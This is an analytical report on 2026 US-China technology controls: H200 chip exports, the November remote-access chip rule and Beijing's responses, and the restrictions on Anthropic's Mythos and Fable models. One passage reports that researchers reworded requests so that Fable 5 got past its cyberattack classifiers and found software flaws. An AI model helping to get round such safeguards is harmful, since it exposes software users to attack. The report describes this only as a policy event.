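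The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity needed for American customers. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment on US soil. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and the application had to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. This would have shown the US government who was using the chips, much as China's mineral licences show the Chinese government who is using Chinese gallium.

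The change applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials would still refuse, by default, applications to ship chips from a third country or to a Chinese company's data centre abroad.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia had similarly told investors in 2025 that it wanted to win over every developer and make American AI technology the world's standard. Beijing wants Chinese developers to write software for Huawei's chips, so this goal gave it a reason to refuse the H200.

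### From no purchases to a small allowance

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in January that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In April the US Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had bought none, according to Lohn. By then, American licensing was not the main obstacle. Reuters reported in May that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that month that the company did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

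Beijing eased its position in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, according to the news site The Information. Each company had to say how many it needed, and *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that it also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The total might be less than 200,000, under half of what Chinese firms had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). The allowance was for training. For inference, or running a finished model for its users, Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

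Nvidia's first deliveries of H200 chips to China were small. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that the number shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August the Financial Times found that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips in recent weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). The first shipments made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026).

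| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| US limit, if all ten approved firms may buy as many as ByteDance and Tencent | up to 1,000,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Requested by Chinese firms by July | more than 400,000 |
| Likely Chinese allowance reported in July | under 200,000 |
| Received by each of several large firms by early November | about 10,000 |

Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland and said they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there could meet both governments' conditions. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong cannot supply the electricity to run them. Many of the chips may therefore be idle.

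Two unnamed people gave Reuters the figure of 600,000, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of these chips arrived in less than four months. At $25,000 each, roughly the manufacturer's price of the older H100, they would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia's total revenue for August to October was $115.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That was about $8 billion above a forecast that had assumed no data-centre sales to China. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter also assumed no such sales. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips in Hong Kong, or the figure of 600,000 may be too high.

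### Why Beijing held back

The pattern of approvals best fits a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government with that aim would let companies buy foreign chips only for work that Chinese chips do badly. The July allowance followed this approach, permitting purchases for training but not for inference. Feng quotes analysts who call it a "middle-ground solution" meant to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" and give domestic chipmakers more time. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer in Shanghai, said Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

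The quantities are also consistent with this explanation. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, with more and faster memory. An allowance of 200,000 H200s would therefore equal less than a quarter of the computing power Huawei is likely to produce in 2026, while the million chips that Washington may have been willing to license would exceed Huawei's entire output that year.

A serious objection to this explanation is that Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes even if Nvidia's are available, because a memory shortage limits its output and demand in China is very high. Imports would threaten its later sales more than this year's, because developers who keep writing software for Nvidia's chips will want more of them once Huawei has enough to sell. Beijing may also worry that Chinese companies would stop putting up with the faults in Huawei's products and helping to fix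 them. Protecting Huawei for these reasons would make sense even during a shortage, though it would deprive Chinese AI developers of computing power they need now.

Fear that Washington would later cut off supply is a weaker explanation on its own. Washington had withdrawn and restored the H20 within about three months, so Beijing had good reason to expect that it might lose the H200 as well. But buyers who expect to lose a supply normally stock up while they can, as Chinese firms did with foreign memory before the December 2024 controls. H200s already in China would also keep working after Washington blocked further sales. The fear does explain why Beijing might not want companies to build services that need a steady flow of new Nvidia chips. That makes it more a reason for protecting domestic chipmakers than a competing explanation.

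Chinese officials have also cited cybersecurity, which explains the warning against using H20s for government work better than it explains the July allowance. Officials could argue that the American laboratory tests gave an opportunity to tamper with the chips, and a foreign government might well want a hidden way to switch off or monitor a rival's computers. But in July Beijing let the chips into the companies that train China's most advanced models, where spying or a shutdown would do great damage. A shortage of training capacity would not make a hidden function less dangerous. Officials may have accepted the risk because they needed the chips, but then security was not the deciding factor. The security concern also resembles the same regulator's case against Micron, which suited Chinese industry too.

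It is harder to test whether Beijing was bargaining, because a government that wants a better offer has reason to hide what it would accept. The United States lost out when Beijing refused the chips, partly because Washington was to receive a 25 per cent share of the sales. Beijing might also have hoped that turning down an older chip would get it Blackwell, which Nvidia had been asking permission to sell since 2025. But none of the reports on the July allowance mention an American concession in return. Beijing also told the companies about the allowance privately, whereas it had announced its mineral controls publicly and then traded them for concessions in the truce. When reporters asked about the allowance, a Chinese embassy spokesperson said only that China favoured cooperation and opposed the "weaponisation" of technology. The chips in Hong Kong could still become part of a trade deal,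 since Beijing could admit them quickly.

Each of these explanations could be true even if Beijing was not trying to punish the United States. In the earlier disputes it withheld minerals that American industry needed, whereas here it kept chips from its own companies, which bore most of the harm.

### Whether restored access reverses substitution

Once Washington relented, Chinese companies largely tried to switch back to Nvidia's chips, as would be expected if they had switched to domestic ones only because they could not get Nvidia's. They asked Beijing for more than 400,000 H200s and kept buying on the unofficial market, where the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan by the end of October. That price was a quote, not a confirmed sale (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, 2026). Still, such prices would be hard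 to explain if Chinese chips had become good substitutes.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) puts their combined list price above $35 billion. Nvidia may be able to deliver only 5 to 10 per cent of the cards, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). Buyers who expect to receive a fraction of an order often ask for more than they need, so the true demand is probably smaller. The orders still show demand for American chips from three of the companies best placed to buy Chinese ones.

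James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that the H200 has arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips have already taken the market. That may be true of Nvidia's sales, but market share is not enough to show that customers prefer Chinese chips, because Beijing has closed part of the market by order. The applications and prices suggest that these restrictions matter more than competition, at least for training.

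So far, Chinese companies seem willing to go back to Nvidia's chips, but Beijing seems reluctant to let them. Its older self-sufficiency policy does not fully explain this, because for years after adopting it, Beijing let companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely, and then the A800 and H800. By 2025, Washington had shown that it would cut off supply, and Beijing had a usable Huawei alternative to protect. American denial caused the first change and probably contributed to the second. Lifting the controls undoes neither change, so a government that denies a technology may not be able to restore the earlier market by reversing its decision.

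This conclusion rests on two limited offers. The H20 was a deliberately weakened chip, and the H200 was an older one that came with a fee, a cap on volume and a licence that Washington could withdraw. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond if Washington offered Nvidia's latest chips with a believable promise of continued supply, and Washington has shown no sign of doing so. Beijing's present policy will be easier to judge as Chinese chips become better at training. If the analysts are right that the July allowance was meant to buy time, Beijing can be expected to reduce it then, even if companies still want Nvidia's chips.

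## Official words and actions after the November 2026 chip rule

In November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of Nvidia's best chips abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. The rule took effect anyway, and a week after the threat Beijing extended a concession on minerals that it could have let lapse. By 25 November it had announced no retaliation. Chinese ministries have answered each major round of US chip controls in similar words, but what followed has ranged from a broad export ban within a day to no visible penalty for months, so their wording is a poor guide to what Beijing will do.

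### What the rule requires

The rule appeared on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once but which officials can still revise after public comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.)

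One of the two main restrictions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Bureau also warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

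The other restriction covers remote computing. An exporter needs a licence to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure that the H200 rule uses. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as one. Chinese companies may still be able to rent smaller clusters at unconnected sites, which would help them run finished models more than train new ones.

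The remote-computing restriction also covers chips that Nvidia sold long ago. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator now needs a licence. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or they "face future export restrictions".

Two provisions soften the rule. Officials will judge applications for remote computing case by case, and the restriction does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which select products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption should protect much of the foreign business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, but not their training of advanced models.

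The Bureau calls the remote-computing control a "logical extension" of existing rules, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. It argues that advanced models can help an adversary develop weapons, spy through computer networks and steal algorithms. The same document formally repeals the January 2025 regulation on AI exports, which the government had never enforced, and deletes the export category that the regulation had created for AI model weights.

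### Two warnings and a longer pause

China's foreign and commerce ministries both replied on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry was more specific, saying that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and asking Washington to return to consultation. It added that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", in the English wording of Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The threat is also conditional in the Chinese text, where an "if" precedes it.

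Washington arguably met that condition two days later, when the rule took effect. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. China's official account of the meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor the trade truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries must "manage differences".

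The truce had suspended China's December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 November 2026. As The Straits Times points out, China could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, without announcing anything new. Instead, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. It announced the extension on 24 November, a day after Washington put the cloud company Megaspeed on the Entity List. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a pledge from a summit in May.

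The extension is better evidence of restraint than silence would have been, because the ban would have returned if officials had not acted. But the concession was small, since the new suspension lasts two months and the earlier one lasted a year. Global Times reported that the separate ban on exports to US military users stayed in force. The earlier suspension had also brought little Chinese gallium to American buyers in its first six months.

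### Why Beijing waited

According to The Straits Times, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, said Beijing was being patient because US agencies have "different practices" and Washington was still deciding what it wanted. He said China could still act, and that its response would depend on how much the rule hurt Chinese companies.

The first part of this explanation is hard to accept. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it was not the work of one stray agency, and the Treasury Secretary had been closely involved in the trade talks with China. Blaming the agencies lets Beijing oppose the rule without accusing Trump of breaking his word, which may be why Zhou did it. His point about harm is more convincing. Nobody yet knows how many licences Washington will grant or how strictly it will check data centres, and operators of existing centres have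 until February to apply.

Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks Beijing is keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce. In his view, China has not accepted the chip rule and keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next rule goes further. This fits the events of November well, since Beijing condemned the rule but a week later still kept its commitments on minerals and aircraft. But Beijing can reverse this choice. In October 2025 it did the opposite and used rare earths to get a US export control suspended.

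Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thinks China had probably planned the extension before Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia but may have announced it a few days early as a message to Trump. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier in November, and Trump lobbied the company to bring him back. Huang is one of the most prominent American supporters of selling advanced chips to China, so Wilder believes Trump's support for him reassured Beijing. Zhao disagrees that Beijing was rewarding Huang's return, and The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection. Even if Wilder is right, his theory explains only why China announced the extension on a Tuesday rather than at the end of that week.

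Beijing also had reasons for restraint that had little to do with this rule. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials, so a quiet relationship with Washington is useful to him. Analysts in a Reuters report, republished by AsiaOne, said that a fragile truce suits China. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises "step by step", which leaves it with something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher.

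Industrial policy may also have made the rule easier for Beijing to tolerate. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has more reason to use Huawei's, and Beijing had spent the previous year steering companies toward them. This may have made an immediate penalty seem less urgent, though it cannot have made the rule welcome, because Huawei could not quickly replace the rented chips.

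### Dates on which the restraint could end

Several deadlines fall within three months of the rule.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| End of 2026 | The US trade representative expects to finish an investigation of industrial overcapacity, which could lead to new tariffs on Chinese goods |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires, including China's suspension of its October 2025 rare-earth rules |
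| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the chip rule close |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of the mineral ban expires |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres must have licences to keep serving large Chinese customers |

The G20 meeting is the most likely occasion for renewing the truce. If the presidents don't renew it, the mineral suspension will last 17 days longer than the truce, so Beijing will know the truce has ended before it has to decide about gallium. If Zhou is right that China's reaction depends on the damage to its companies, the February deadline matters at least as much, because Chinese customers could then start losing access to data centres they already use.

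### Whether the wording predicts retaliation

This section compares the ministries' first reply to each of the four main chip rules with what Beijing did next. Delays are counted from the day Washington announced each rule.

| US rule | Language of the Chinese reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US wants to keep its "technological hegemony"; China "strongly opposes" the controls | Security review of Micron after 175 days |
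| October 2023 | China will take "necessary measures" | Licences for graphite after 3 days |
| December 2024 | "Typical economic coercion"; "unilateral bullying" | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony after 1 day |
| November 2026 | "Typical economic coercion"; "necessary steps"; countermeasures if the US persists | Mineral ban suspended for two more months; no retaliation by day 9 |

The 2022 replies were the mildest. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the United States would "only hurt and isolate itself" (Reuters, *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls*, 2022). *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) reports the commerce ministry's opposition. Neither report opens with a threat, and no penalty followed for almost six months. A reader of these two statements alone might not have expected China's later action against Micron.

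A year later the commerce ministry promised "necessary measures", according to Global Times' *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls* (2023), or "all necessary measures", according to Associated Press' *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023). The graphite licences came two days later, though they may have had more to do with electric vehicles than with chips. The ministry used the phrase again after the US affiliates rule of September 2025, and the rare-earth rules followed ten days later. The phrase had therefore been a reasonable predictor of action, but after the foreign ministry promised "necessary steps" in November 2026, the only steps visible by 25 November were conciliatory.

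The phrase "typical economic coercion" does not reliably predict China's next action either. The commerce ministry used it on 2 December 2024, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures* (2024), one day before banning the three metals. The foreign ministry used it on 17 November 2026, one week before the commerce ministry extended the suspension of that ban.

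The conditional threat looks more promising because it named countermeasures and the condition for taking them, but a similar threat had gone unfulfilled. In August 2026 the commerce ministry warned that further US restrictions on Chinese entities would bring more countermeasures. The chip rule was such a restriction, and Beijing had not carried out the August threat by 25 November. One possible reason is that the August warning concerned telecoms rules and the ministry never meant it to cover chips. Another is that a phrase like "insist on going its own way" has no fixed meaning. Washington could be said to insist when the rule takes effect, when it refuses the first licence or when it issues the final version. Beijing can choose among these dates.

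Governments also make conditional threats in the hope of not having to carry them out. If Washington had withdrawn the rule and China had done nothing, the threat would have worked, and it would be a mistake to count it as a false alarm. The rule stayed in force in November 2026, so the threat had failed at least for the moment, though it could still influence how generously officials grant licences.

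A mild reply is also hard to interpret. In May 2026 Washington moved to close a gap in how its chip controls applied to Chinese companies' overseas units (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026). Asked in June about US efforts to close such loopholes, China's commerce ministry only urged Washington to correct its "wrong practices" (Xinhua, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*, 2026). China retaliated against the United States two months later, but cited telecoms restrictions as the reason.

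### Retaliation during the truce

That August package shows that the truce does not rule out retaliation. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), China tightened controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the United States and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. It also barred six US organisations from dealing with anyone in China and suspended some factory inspections by American certification agencies. The commerce ministry was responding to a series of restrictions that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, had placed on products and services including drones, routers, submarine cables and testing laboratories.

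The ministry described its measures as "overall restrained", and some closely matched the American ones. The ministry's measures came nine months after the Busan meeting, and it complained of repeated US restrictions throughout that period. Beijing can evidently let grievances build up before responding to several at once. Nine days without retaliation in November 2026 are therefore weak evidence that China will not retaliate, even though it had answered most US measures since 2023 within ten days.

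The August package was also unusual because the commerce ministry openly called it a response to US restrictions. By contrast, the ministry described the far more damaging rare-earth rules of October 2025 as a legitimate step to "refine its export control system", and cited the military uses of rare earths. Officials can thus retaliate without saying so, just as they can threaten retaliation and not carry it out.

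### Xi on containment and self-reliance

Xi speaks about technology denial less often than his ministries do, and usually in more general terms. In March 2023 he told legislators from Jiangsu province that China needed to become self-reliant in science and technology faster. The next day he told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Beijing opened the Micron review later that month.

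These events are not necessarily connected, because the self-reliance theme is much older than the controls. The 2014 chip policy already had that aim. Xi also stressed self-reliance in his report to the Communist Party congress on 16 October 2022, nine days after the first US chip package. A congress report takes many months to prepare, so the package can hardly have been the source of that theme. Such speeches are useful for understanding the direction of Chinese policy, but not much use for predicting whether a particular US rule will bring a penalty.

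Xi has made at least one conditional threat himself. In a phone call in April 2024, he told President Biden that China would not sit back and watch if the United States insisted on suppressing its high-tech development. Washington issued its third chip package that December, and China banned the mineral exports a day later. The retaliation came eight months after the threat, and Xi had given no hint on the call of what China would do. Together with the 2026 cases, this suggests that China makes conditional threats both when it later retaliates and when it holds back.

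### Better clues than the statements

Beijing's circumstances changed more between these rounds than its language did. In October 2022 it was still building the legal system it would later use for mineral controls. By December 2024 the system was complete, and Biden had seven weeks left in office, so Beijing had little to gain from sparing his administration. In November 2026 Beijing still had that system, but it also stood to lose the truce, which kept US tariffs lower and the affiliates rule suspended.

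The main problem with this explanation is that Beijing also wanted a deal with Trump in autumn 2025, yet it issued its harshest controls three weeks before the two presidents met. The affiliates rule may have provoked Beijing more than the 2026 rule did, because it applied to many companies automatically and went against a reported American promise. The 2026 rule leaves more room for licences and gives existing data centres three months. If that difference explains Beijing's restraint, the number of licences Washington refuses in early 2027 will be a better warning of retaliation than another statement from either ministry.

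## Withheld AI models: Mythos and Fable

American developers had always withheld the weights of their closed AI models, and in 2026 they and the US government began to restrict even the use of some models. Anthropic, a leading US developer, kept its Mythos model from China, and in June the US government barred all foreigners from using two Anthropic models for 18 days. Chinese officials feared that Washington would use Mythos against China, and the Chinese government later proposed export controls on Chinese AI. But in early August Beijing was not preparing immediate action against Anthropic or other American AI developers.

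### The weight rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also put export controls on the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, and officials would have refused licences for China by default. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the rule applied to the models' weights but not to the models themselves, so foreigners could still have used closed models over the internet.

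Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The formal repeal came only with the chip rule of November 2026.

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule when it came out and promised "necessary measures". China next imposed mineral controls three weeks later, but in response to a tariff. Washington gained little goodwill by withdrawing the rule in May, because on the same day the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law, and Beijing protested against that warning.

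We can infer little from this episode about how China would react to better-guarded weights. The rule never took effect, and no American developer was offering Chinese customers the weights it covered. China protested the whole package, including the chip controls, which threatened Chinese companies much more than the controls on weights did.

### Anthropic's restrictions and a request in Singapore

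Anthropic closed its services to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, citing US national security. An executive said the move would cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to RTÉ. Many Chinese customers got around the ban. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese start-ups and big technology companies kept using Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic later began asking some customers for a government identity document and a photo of themselves.

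Mythos was harder to access because Anthropic did not sell it to the public. In April 2026 the company gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies and institutions. It said the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that wider distribution would be too risky. By June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Members use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them.

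A representative of a Chinese think tank then asked Anthropic for access at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, and Anthropic refused. The Carnegie Endowment had organised the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial conversation that can help prepare official talks. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times article, reports that the exchange alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

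That is an inference by American officials. Chinese think tanks often have close ties to the government, but their staff can also raise their own ideas, and an unofficial meeting is a good place to do so. If the officials were right, the Chinese state asked for Mythos before or while trying any other way to get it. Nothing similar happened with chips, which Chinese companies could buy from smugglers.

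### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public, and Mythos 5 is for a small number of Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable 5 and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. An older Claude model answers those requests instead.

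Amazon researchers soon found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws it should have refused to look for. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on 11 June. The next evening the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

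China was part of the official justification. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The news site Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

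But the directive applied to all foreigners, so it treated a British hospital and a Canadian law-firm employee the same way as a Chinese spy. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require licences for every foreigner on grounds that concern the military intelligence services of a few countries. The department also acted quickly, without the usual consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive had refused. On this account, a weakness in one product and a quarrel with its maker prompted the directive, not a plan to deny AI to China.

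The directive also added little to what Anthropic already withheld from China. Anthropic had banned Chinese-controlled companies nine months earlier, so the directive mainly affected those that used Claude in secret. Even the capability that had alarmed officials may not have been scarce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had an interest in that result.

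### When the government freed Mythos

News reports disagree about when the restrictions on Mythos ended. The statements of Lutnick and Anthropic give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreigners; Anthropic shuts it off for everyone | Licence needed for all foreigners; Anthropic shuts it off for everyone |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for organisations on a government list |
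| 30 June | Controls end | Controls end |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available again to approved US organisations; wider access still under discussion |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 only for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

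Sources disagree about what happened four days later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that both models were available again to their respective users. A Reuters report of 8 July, republished in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), said that Washington had lifted the controls on Fable but that only some "trusted" US organisations could use Mythos. Lutnick's announcement settles the legal point, since it withdrew the controls of 12 June and stated that exporting "the Mythos or Fable models" no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

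Mythos was therefore free of legal restrictions from 30 June. Few organisations could use it even then, as Reuters reported, because Anthropic had always chosen who had access. The company said it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" on access for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad, so officials kept some informal influence. The legal change made no practical difference to China, because Anthropic continued to withhold the model as it had before June.

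### Fear of a weapon

Chinese officials seem to have worried more about Mythos being used against China than about Chinese companies lacking access to it. Two people familiar with the commerce ministry's discussions told Reuters in July that the authorities feared the model could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times, 2026) reported the same fear a month later. Officials also questioned why Anthropic would not let China use its systems for normal purposes.

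Withholding the model was only one source of this fear. If the United States has a powerful tool for breaking into computers, China has reason to worry whether or not it has a copy. A copy would still help, because Chinese defenders could use it to look for the same flaws first. Glasswing gives that advantage to companies that Anthropic has approved. Chinese users of Microsoft or Apple products benefit from the resulting repairs, but companies in the programme have little reason to look for flaws in Chinese-made software.

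Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that such models changed China's position much. He argues that China was already very vulnerable to US sabotage and espionage, and that AI made it "vulnerable in a new way". He adds that finding serious flaws takes expert staff and a lot of computing power as well as a good model. The officials' reported anxiety suggests that they saw a bigger change than he does, though they may have exaggerated it to get money for cyber defence or a better position in talks.

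As of 4 August, this fear had not led to retaliation. Sources told The Business Times that Beijing was not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or other US developers and wanted to keep relations warm before a planned summit in September. But they said officials were drawing up responses in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, and were considering sanctions and adding American developers to one of China's lists of restricted companies. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against developers that stole intellectual property, amid American complaints that Chinese companies were using the outputs of US models to copy them.

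Beijing was thus preparing to respond to penalties on Chinese companies, while it met the withholding of Mythos with questions and complaints. In the chip and tariff disputes, it had also retaliated against government measures, whereas a developer that guards its weights better does not penalise any Chinese company. But the approaching summit gave Beijing another reason for restraint, so its behaviour that summer may not show how it would act when relations are worse.

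The tone became harsher at the end of August, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and set conditions for talks on AI. It said the United States must first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also wanted all sides to agree on where "genuine security threats" end and "mere technological competition" begins, which would give Beijing a say in what Washington may withhold on security grounds. The account often signals official thinking, but its posts commit the government to less than a ministry statement would.

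### Calls for a Chinese Mythos

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, said publicly that China needed to develop its own Mythos. His company sells to government agencies and large businesses, so it would profit if those customers agreed. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 360 launched a model during the June shutdown and presented it as an alternative to Anthropic's.

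The launch came within 15 days of the directive, too soon for the directive to have caused the model's development. 360 may have started work on the model after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, or earlier. The shutdown gave 360 a good moment to advertise. In Japan, an American ally, Sakana AI launched a rival model at the same time. In Europe, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and politicians renewed their calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under national control. A sudden loss of access evidently makes people in friendly countries want substitutes too. Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese developers could now advertise their models as more reliable than American ones, as well as cheaper.

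By August, China had no open equivalent of Mythos. Webster cites an analysis in which the US and British governments rated leading Chinese models significantly behind the best American ones in offensive cyber ability. Chinese models were closer in general ability. In early August, Alibaba published results in which its Qwen3.8-Max matched and sometimes beat Fable 5. Developers usually need many months to build such a model, so most of this progress must have been under way before June.

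Substitution therefore works differently here than in chipmaking tools, where Chinese firms gained customers because foreign supply was unreliable. Chinese AI developers already had a large home market, because Beijing's internet censorship blocks American AI services and the American companies refuse Chinese customers. Withholding one more model could do little more to protect that market. It could give the Chinese government a reason to pay for a specialised hacking model, but Zhou's appeal and 360's launch are evidence only that the company is seeking such orders.

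### Beijing's controls on its own models

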